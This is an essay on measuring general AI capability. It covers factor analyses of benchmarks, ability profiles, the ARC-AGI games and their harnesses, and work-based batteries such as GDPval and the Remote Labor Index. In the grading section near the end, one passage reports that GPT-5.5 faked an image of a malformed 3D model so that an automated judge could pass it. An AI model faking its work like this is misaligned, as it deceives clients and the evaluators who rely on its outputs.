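Both lists rest on the assumption that categories drawn from the study of people are useful for describing machines. This is a big assumption for CHC theory, because factor analysis finds only differences among the people tested, so something all adults do about equally well doesn't produce a factor. For example, nearly every adult knows that a cup behind a box still exists, so there is no reason to test adults for this in an intelligence test. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, make a similar point about hiring.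 Employers look for skills that distinguish candidates and take basic ones for granted, which isn't safe with machines.

Researchers have also run factor analyses on AI models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac expected to find CHC factors such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that they instead found a general factor behind every benchmark and one other factor that mixed reading and writing with subject knowledge. Their sample included 591 models and 12 tests, according to Reynolds's *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (2026).

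Other samples also yield one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten benchmarks, and a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure is 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% for the general factor in people.

Larger models with more training tend to be better at most things. That is enough to make scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, so such figures don't show that models have a single faculty of intelligence. The pattern also depends on which models are in the sample. Reynolds cites an analysis by Krakauer in which the largest component's share of the variance fell from 92% in 2023–2024 to 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. With only four benchmarks, Krakauer couldn't confirm a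 second factor.

*CogBattery* (2026) compares the structure of human and machine abilities more directly, by giving cognitive tasks to both people and 54 language models. Sorting the models' 12 main scores into five groups based on human abilities did not reliably improve on leaving them ungrouped. In one set of five tasks, the human grouping was stronger in people (0.158) than in models (−0.022), but the 95% interval for the difference included zero (−0.102 to 0.371). The test was also weak, since in 100 simulations with grouping about as strong as in people, the interval for the improvement excluded zero only 26 times. These results leave open whether machine abilities divide along the same lines as human ones.

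Reynolds separates two uses of CHC theory that these results affect differently. The first is organising a battery's content, which can prevent it from consisting of one familiar kind of question even if machines don't share the human factors. The second is interpreting scores as measures of underlying abilities, which requires evidence from machines. A short memory test can be informative about a person because people's scores on different memory tests correlate. Without evidence of the same correlations in machines, a grader has to test each related skill separately.

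### Predicting success from a profile

Even if the human factors don't fit, a profile of abilities could still be useful if it predicted what a system can do. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested this without factor analysis. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate how demanding a question is, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. They left out working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative for AI systems.

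GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, with rank correlations from 0.75 to 0.94. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each scale, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher and fitted a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a)))

where d is the demand, s is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability. When the demand equals the ability, the model succeeds half the time.

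An ability in this sense barely depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, unlike an average score. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the questions that mainly tested knowledge of natural science, and its measured ability was 4.3. Repeating the hardest of those questions 500 times would push the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. But somebody still has to choose the scales, and a claim of generality would need a rule for how high each ability must be.

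The demand ratings also predicted which individual questions a model would get right. Zhou and colleagues scored a predictor based on these ratings by how often it ranked a correctly answered question above a failed one, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the question text matched it on familiar tasks (0.84) but scored lower on new tasks (0.79), and the gap was much wider on new benchmarks.

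That is good evidence that ability profiles carry over to unfamiliar questions. But the questions were all text from existing benchmarks, and few tested social or spatial skills, so they aren't much like the work in most jobs. Some of the predictive power also comes from features other than mental abilities, such as how unusual a question is.

Prunty and colleagues took the method closer to work in August 2026. They had two models rate how much each of about 19,500 benchmark questions demanded 18 capabilities. They dropped two capabilities, including attention and inhibitory control, because the models' ratings hardly agreed, which suggests that attention is hard to isolate even when testers try to. They merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demanded one often demanded others, and estimated profiles for six AI systems from Google and OpenAI.

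For the work side, they used questionnaires from 410 employees in six fields. Each chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, then divided 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most for each activity. The suitability of a system for an activity is a weighted average of its capabilities,

log S = Σ wₖcₖ

where cₖ is the logarithm of the system's level on capability k and wₖ is that capability's share of the points.

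All six systems had similarly shaped profiles, strong on factual memory, language and social understanding and weak on planning actions and keeping track of objects. They averaged 46% correct on questions that required understanding objects out of sight, compared with 56–65% for the other seven capabilities. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, from coding to building rapport. The ranking changed little between activities because employees consistently gave most of their points to planning, memory and language. The profiles were therefore little more useful than an overall score for choosing among these six systems.

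Prunty and colleagues measured how important a capability is to a task, not how much of it the task demands. Their scores can therefore compare systems but don't give any system's chance of success, and they haven't checked the scores against results at work. They also note that employees described what the work requires of a person. An AI system may do the same work differently, for example by relying on patterns from its training data where a programmer would rely on planning.

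Neither AGI framework establishes that its scores predict real-world performance. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is weak in any faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do, but say that the link to real-world performance still needs evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that their score predicts automation. A low score on their battery is a reason to doubt that a system matches the human mind, but only an indirect reason to doubt that it can do a particular job.

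### Weaknesses behind workarounds

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that tests of real tasks can also mislead because a system may use one ability to cover for the lack of another. These workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", give an impression of generality that may break down. A model that can't store new memories can reread a long record of earlier work every time it answers. This is slow and takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up in a database, but this doesn't give it a lasting memory of its own experience.

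Ability tests are useful because they can expose such a weakness before it causes a failure. It is less clear that a system should lose points for working around the weakness. The Levels of AGI scale rates a system on what it can do, regardless of how it does it, and people also keep diaries and look things up. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. They acknowledge that this makes some tests harder to interpret, since a memory test doesn't measure what a system remembers if it can search the web. They would give people in the human baseline the same tools.

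A grader who accepted saved notes as memory could add up to 10 points to GPT-5's score without any change to the model. Whether that would be too generous depends on how well the notes work. If systems with notes still lose track of long projects, the zero for memory storage is a useful warning. If they finish those projects as reliably as people do, the zero describes how they work but is a poor guide to what they can do.

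## Testing with tasks the system has never seen

A system can get the same high score on a reasoning test by reasoning well or by having been trained on thousands of similar questions. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, concluded that a test of general intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns, using tasks that neither the system nor its developers could have prepared for.

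### Skill can be bought

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can reach any level of skill at a fixed task by using enough training data, letting the system practise on millions of examples, or enough prior knowledge, writing what they know about the task into the program. Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it with abilities that also work on other things. A chess program's skill is mostly evidence of its programmers' intelligence. In Chollet's view, no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

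He defines intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skill. In simplified form, his measure is the average, over a stated scope of tasks, of

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it meets the task, and experience is what it takes in while learning the task. Generalization difficulty is how far the task departs from that experience. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a game that is equally unfamiliar to both. If one takes 10 rounds and the other takes 10,000, the first is more intelligent under this definition. The full definition is uncomputable for the same reason as Legg and Hutter's measure. It also requires a scope, which is another name for a task universe. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts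 that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

### The grid puzzles

Chollet published the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that an object is a single thing that persists. Every puzzle is unique, so memorised answers don't help.

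*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds per puzzle. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, made rapid progress around the same time. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but required longer chains of reasoning. The foundation tested it on more than 400 untrained people, who took about 300 seconds per puzzle.

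Top scores on both tests are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on very large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. Chollet warned about raising scores through this kind of training. A percentage score also leaves out efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than 1,000.

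### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the controls or the goal. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes are no advantage. The core knowledge that players need now includes simple physics and the idea that some objects pursue goals, but the games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether a single program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too alike.

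Ten members of the public attempted each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidates, with a median time of 7.4 minutes. The foundation considered a game only if at least two people finished every level the first time they played it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

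The score compares how many actions a system takes with a human baseline, the median count among the people who completed the level. If the baseline is h and the system takes a actions, it earns

S = (h/a)²

for the level. The designers cap h/a at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Later levels weigh more: in a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the total is the average over all games.

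Squaring the ratio can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline. It earns a quarter of the credit on each level and scores 25%. Another matches the baseline on the first three levels, then gets stuck, and scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Without the square, the slower system would score 50% and rank higher. The foundation squares the ratio to separate near-human play from wasteful play, which is reasonable, but it means the score isn't the share of games a system can win.

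The score counts only moves in the game. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system can calculate for any length of time between moves without penalty. The score also ignores everything a model learned before the game began, so it captures only part of the experience in Chollet's formula. The games are meant to be unfamiliar in order to hold priors constant, which is easier to do for people than for a model trained on much of the internet.

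The foundation divided the games into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its contest. The public games are easier and serve as a demonstration. The hidden games mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles. Scores from different sets aren't comparable.

### From under 1% to 100%

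When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by the next two models, which did no better. Often a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. Models also mistook a game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves following the wrong rules. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character, then applied the same theory to the second level and never recovered.

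*Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, in The Decoder, reported the first big jump, from 7.8% to 30.2% in July. The selected official scores in the table come from ARC Prize's listings and, for the later standard results, from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
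| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra, with the better of its two harnesses, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected that even after AI systems could win, they would still need far more exploration than people.

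Astra was efficient in its moves, but it cost more than human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received roughly $13 per game before bonuses. Chollet's definition alone doesn't settle whether efficiency in moves or in money matters for a claim of generality.

### Two scores for one model

The standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its replies. Models like Astra also reason in private before they reply, and the harness discards this reasoning after every move. OpenAI complained about this in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had to figure out each game afresh every turn and could no longer see its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's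 researchers kept the private reasoning and replaced the cut-off with "compaction", which summarises old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize answered that a common setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By the time ARC Prize tested Astra, it was reporting results both with and without those settings. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves a model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

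The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from runs with different settings for how hard the model reasons. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The setting therefore hardly affected the score when Astra could keep its earlier reasoning. The standard score measures how well the model plays when it must write down whatever it will need later, whereas the adapter lets it build on its earlier thinking.

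ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. A shared interface is useful for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move. The human baseline is also less fixed than "100%" makes it sound. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The semi-private games are harder, so even Astra's lower score is probably above the average tester's.

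Other harnesses do much more than preserve memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan moves. If a game's score was below 80, the team reran it with a second model or setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%.

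These results show how much software around a model can add, but success on the public games is weak evidence of generality. The foundation released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human solutions. In its earlier trials, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The foundation objects that such tests can measure the intelligence of whoever designed the harness, which is the point Chollet made about chess programs. This objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, a general way of managing memory that Astra used on games ARC Prize keeps hidden.

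### A narrow universe

ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this for Astra, which some executives had called AGI, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). ARC Prize describes the games as tightly bounded, with predictable mechanics and fixed goals, unlike the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* goes further, warning that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The tests also have poor ecological validity, since hardly anyone needs to move coloured blocks around a grid without being told the rules.

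ARC Prize replies that the games are a "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also demand. An agent using an unfamiliar website or a company's internal software has to explore it, guess how it works and drop wrong guesses. The mistakes in the 160 runs resemble mistakes seen in this kind of work. They would be hard to trace in an office task, where an agent's knowledge of similar offices could hide a failure to learn.

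This is a good argument for using the games to diagnose failures, but a less convincing one for treating the score as a measure of generality, because systems have scored poorly on the games while doing well elsewhere, and the reverse. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% after it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The harness explains some of that gap. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra achieved a nearly perfect score on the games, yet OpenAI reported 57.9% for it on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which test more practical work. Those tests have their own scales, so the figures don't show that Astra performs worse than people, but its mastery of the games clearly didn't carry over in full.

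Purpose-built systems are another reason for doubt. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Contest entries run under tight computing limits and, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains, their makers design them for the competition. If a specialised system can score higher than Astra did with the standard harness, a high score needs the kind of background check Chollet wanted for chess programs. The contest uses a different set of games, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

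It is also unclear how well the games isolate reasoning. People see a coloured picture, while the models in OpenAI's tests received each frame as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes performance mainly to perception rather than planning. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could solve a game in the same text format once a harness supplied the right strategy. That shows the format doesn't rule out success, but perception could still make the games harder for models than for people.

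The foundation chooses tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) and replaces them as systems catch up. Systems took about five years to catch up on ARC-AGI-1 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas. Testing systems on such tasks is an effective way to refute a claim of generality, much like the search for counterexamples that Morris and colleagues recommend. But tasks selected because current systems fail them can't be used to estimate how well those systems do across all the tasks people care about.

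## Sampling tasks from paid work

A designer can collect tasks that people already do instead of inventing tasks that no system has seen. Jobs are a convenient source because governments and marketplaces record what workers do and what they earn. A battery made this way should have high ecological validity, as the Levels of AGI scale requires. But the term conflates two properties of a test, and a battery can easily have one without the other.

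### Situations need sampling too

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who trained in Vienna and later worked at Berkeley, introduced the term in the 1940s. His larger complaint was that psychologists took care over sampling people but almost none over sampling situations. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, gives the example of studies on how well people judge one another's character. Researchers would recruit up to several hundred judges, then often have them all assess the same one or two people. Such a study supports conclusions about judges in general, but one or two cases are too few to show how well they judge other people.

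Brunswik's remedy was to define a population of situations, in effect a task universe, and draw from it at random, as a pollster draws voters. *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik’s Representative Design* (Wolf, 2005) quotes a 1943 passage in which he asks for tests drawn from "the universe of the requirements a person happens to face". *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes how he tried the method. Over four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The 180 situations therefore contained easy and hard cases in roughly the proportions she met them. In *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments* (1956), Brunswik calls the full method "a formidable task in practice".

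He named the method *representative design*. He used "ecological validity" more narrowly, for the correlation between a cue and the thing it helps to predict. In an example from Dhami and colleagues, a judge deciding on bail may look at a defendant's ties to the community. The ecological validity of that cue is how strongly such ties predict whether defendants abscond. Later psychologists used the term for how closely an experiment resembles everyday life, and the two ideas merged.

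Hammond regarded the new usage of "ecological validity" as a corruption. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, object that researchers rarely define the term, yet use it to dismiss each other's experiments. They want researchers to stop referring to "the real world" and name the particular setting they want to draw conclusions about. A study of where people look while baking a cake together is informative about baking, but it can't represent real-world interaction in general, because no such single category exists. Pinson (2025) examined publications of the engineering society IEEE and counted 37 instances in which the term had no definition, and 44 in which it appeared only in the title or abstract. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accepts the change of meaning more readily, since ideas evolve, but warns against using the term as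 a formality in one's own work or to attack other people's.

Banaji (1989) questioned the demand for everyday tasks in research, with a satirical story about early chemists who wanted their field to study rising dough and curdling sauces. Artificial tests such as the ARC games can help diagnose failures, but a claim of generality is about performance across a population of tasks, the kind of claim Brunswik had in mind.

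An AI test needs separate checks for how realistic each task is and how well the whole set represents the work. A hundred genuine tax returns are completely realistic, but they are a poor sample of an accountant's work if half of that work is advising clients. A set of simplified exercises could cover the same work in the right proportions without being realistic. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and found that none met the standard it expects of employees. Those tasks are fully realistic, but they all come from one organisation.

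A professional can judge whether a single task is realistic by looking at it, but judging whether a set of tasks is representative requires a *sampling frame*, the list from which the designer draws the sample.

### GDPval starts from wages

For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector they looked for the five mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings, and ended up with 44. To decide which occupations qualified, they took each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had GPT-4o label each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, after weighting by relevance, importance and frequency. Together the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

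Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote the tasks, basing them on work they had done. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the expert's finished work. At least three people reviewed every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The headline scores come from a public subset of 220, five for each occupation.

The filters removed much of what these professionals do. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical tasks and work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. The battery can therefore test the slides a sales manager prepares but not the meeting where she presents them. By their count, the public tasks involve 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, or 14%, and 26 of 41 broader work activities.

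The experts also chose which pieces of work to submit, so the tasks aren't a random sample in Brunswik's sense. People asked for a good test task may well pick something tidy and self-contained. The weighting is odd too, because total pay determines which occupations are included, but each supplies five tasks to the score whether it employs a few thousand people or a few million.

Experts in the same occupation as the task read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, counting it as half agreement when one grader chose a tie and another chose a winner.

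Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025, when graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. In the paper's cost analysis, GPT-4o has a win rate of 12.5% and the newer GPT-5 has a win rate of 39.0%.

For more recent models, published results use a variant called GDPval-AA, which scores models in points rather than by their win rate against professionals. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* lists 1,932 points for Claude Fable 5 and 1,890 for Opus 4.8. The software company Vellum lists 1,853 for Fable 5.1 and 1,824 for Opus 5 on a second version, which uses a different scale. These scores help compare models, but they don't measure how often an expert would now prefer a model's work to a colleague's.

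### The Remote Labor Index starts from a marketplace

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 job categories on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped categories that inherently require physical labour, teamwork or dealing with the client, and those whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped work that evaluators couldn't view in a web browser.

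The team then posted job advertisements in the remaining categories and bought projects that freelancers had already finished, for $41 each on average. Most of the 240 projects in the index came this way, and most of the others came from people whose work the team had found online. Each project has a brief, any input files and the professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 categories and include a 3D animation of earbuds, furniture layouts for a flat and a browser game about merging falling objects.

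The professionals who did the work reported a median of 11.5 hours and $200 per project. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633. The average length matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs.

Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and vote on whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

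At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. A later update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, adds that evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects for Fable 5, and that the model would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22.

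Better models explain only part of this rise. For the update, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. In the original tests, the computer-use harness ended sessions after an hour by default, and an average attempt cost $2.34. The center says the critic improved results but doesn't give scores for the same model with and without it.

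### Why one model scored 39% and 1.7%

GPT-5 took both tests in 2025, which makes it the best case for comparing them.

| | GDPval (public set) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | US occupations with high total pay | categories of freelance work |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Typical output | documents, spreadsheets, slides | video, 3D models, drawings, audio |
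| Context | full instructions and files | full brief and files |
| Grading | blind ranking by an expert | comparison with a known reference |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

Part of the gap comes from which work the designers included. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many such projects, so including them "would not provide much information". This is a milder form of ARC's policy of choosing tasks that are hard for machines. It makes sense for tracking progress, but it lowers the score. If writing had made up a fifth of the index and agents had passed half of those projects, the best score at launch would have been 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 12%.

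The mix of the remaining projects also matters. To show that the index resembles the freelance market, Mazeika and colleagues compare it with Upwork's list of categories, which counts every category equally, however many jobs it has. They note that counting jobs instead would give software more weight. Weighting the index that way would probably have raised the scores, since some of the agents' few successes involved code, such as interactive charts.

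File types probably explain much of the rest. An agent can check a report by rereading it, but it has to watch an animation to check it, and open and rotate a 3D model. Agents were bad at these checks. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI's submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some submissions had more than one of these problems. One video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. GPT-5 had a milder version of the same problem on GDPval, where over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling it to inspect its files before submitting them eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

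Context explains less of the gap than one might expect, because both teams made sure the instructions and files were sufficient to finish the work. It matters more when comparing either test with an actual job. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. People at work often get instructions like that, so both tests probably overstate how well the systems would do in a job.

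Grading probably isn't the main reason either. Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's, and GPT-5 often lost on GDPval with work that was good enough to use. When other experts reviewed its losses, they rated the work acceptable, or even better than the professional's, about 70% of the time. Luck can also produce some wins. If graders picked the worse piece a tenth of the time, a model whose work was always worse would still win 10% of comparisons. But GPT-4o's 12.5% suggests that luck can't account for most of GPT-5's 39%.

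Grading on the Remote Labor Index has its own uncertainty. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between evaluators, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Two of the researchers made a better check by regrading 50 random projects, and they found no wrongly rejected work. A sample of that size could still miss an error rate of up to 5.8%, so the true automation rates might have been several points higher, but still far below 39%.

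Automated grading would have made a bigger difference. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one of those projects, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model of a bathroom. The 3D model was malformed, but a judge would have to open the file to notice.

The index's projects also take people longer, but models were no less successful on the projects that took people more hours. Nobody has separated the causes by experiment, which would require grading the same work under both sets of rules. The available evidence suggests that the kind of work sampled and the files it requires matter most. GPT-5 was close to professionals at producing office documents from complete instructions, but far from them at commissioned design and media work. Neither result is a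 good estimate for paid computer work as a whole.

### Logs of what people ask for

Both batteries start from paid work. A designer could instead start from what people ask AI systems to do, since AI companies have records of many conversations. Researchers already match such conversations to O\*NET tasks to estimate which occupations AI affects.

As a sampling frame, logs come closer than either battery to Brunswik's method of stopping a student at random moments, because a random draw from them yields real requests in their natural proportions. They also preserve whatever context the user gave and include requests nobody would pay for, such as help with a letter to a landlord.

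People mostly bring AI the tasks it is good at, so usage logs overstate its success rate across all work. Suppose an office's work is half writing and half bookkeeping, and its AI assistant succeeds at 90% of the writing and 30% of the bookkeeping. Its success rate across all the work would be 60%. But if the staff delegate each kind of task in proportion to how well the assistant does it, three-quarters of the logged requests are for writing, and the success rate in the logs is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75%. Tasks that the assistant always fails would not appear in the logs.

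A log-based score can also fall when a system improves. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 90% of writing tasks, and the staff give it only writing until it can do 60% of the bookkeeping. If they then give it both in equal amounts, its score drops from 90% to 75%, although it has got better at bookkeeping and no worse at writing. A designer can avoid the drop by keeping the old weights, but those leave out bookkeeping because the staff didn't yet trust the assistant with it.

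Prunty and colleagues call usage-based estimates backward-looking because they show only how people already use today's systems. Patwardhan and colleagues describe usage as a lagging indicator, since new technologies can take decades to spread through an economy, and they built GDPval partly to measure abilities before adoption catches up. Usage logs are a good sampling frame for testing the claim that an assistant handles the tasks its users bring to it, but a claim of generality also has to cover the tasks they have learned not to bring.

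OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers for, and finds that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index whose dates are known are from the five years before its launch. If clients stop hiring people for work that AI does well, the index will gradually stop representing the work that people are hired to do.

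### Whether pay measures value

A designer who samples tasks from paid work can justify the choice by pointing out that someone paid to have them done. Payment is better evidence of a task's value than a researcher's opinion about which puzzles matter. It is also the right kind of evidence for forecasts about employment, or for OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "economically valuable work".

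The two batteries price tasks differently. Patwardhan and colleagues multiply the hours a task takes by the median wage for the occupation. This measures what the task costs to produce, so a slow task gets a higher price than a quick one at the same wage, even if the quick one is more useful. The estimates for the public tasks run from $13 to $4,114, but they don't affect the win rate, which counts every task equally. Mazeika and colleagues use the price that the professional who did each project reported, and publish the agents' total earnings alongside the automation rate.

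Weighting projects by price changes the results. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the available money ($1,720 of $143,991), so its successes were mostly on cheap projects. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less ($858 against $1,180), so the two weightings rank them differently, though with so few successes the order could easily be luck.

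The technology under test can also change prices. If AI pushes the price of a logo from $200 down to $5, logo design loses almost all its weight in a battery that weights tasks by current prices. A system could then lose credit for a skill because that skill had become cheap. Using prices from an earlier date solves this but requires choosing the date.

The more basic objection is that pay depends on scarcity and on what customers can afford. An hour of a corporate lawyer's time costs many times as much as an hour of a childcare worker's, but few people would say it matters that much more. A sampling frame based on wages gives no weight to unpaid care, housework, volunteering or keeping a friend company, although people face these tasks too. Morris and colleagues explicitly wanted tasks with social and artistic value to count.

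GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out most social tasks, even paid ones. GDPval excludes communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes coaching, customer service and the performing arts. The designers left these out because conversations are hard to standardise and replay for graders. As a result, a system could do well on both benchmarks without dealing with an upset customer.

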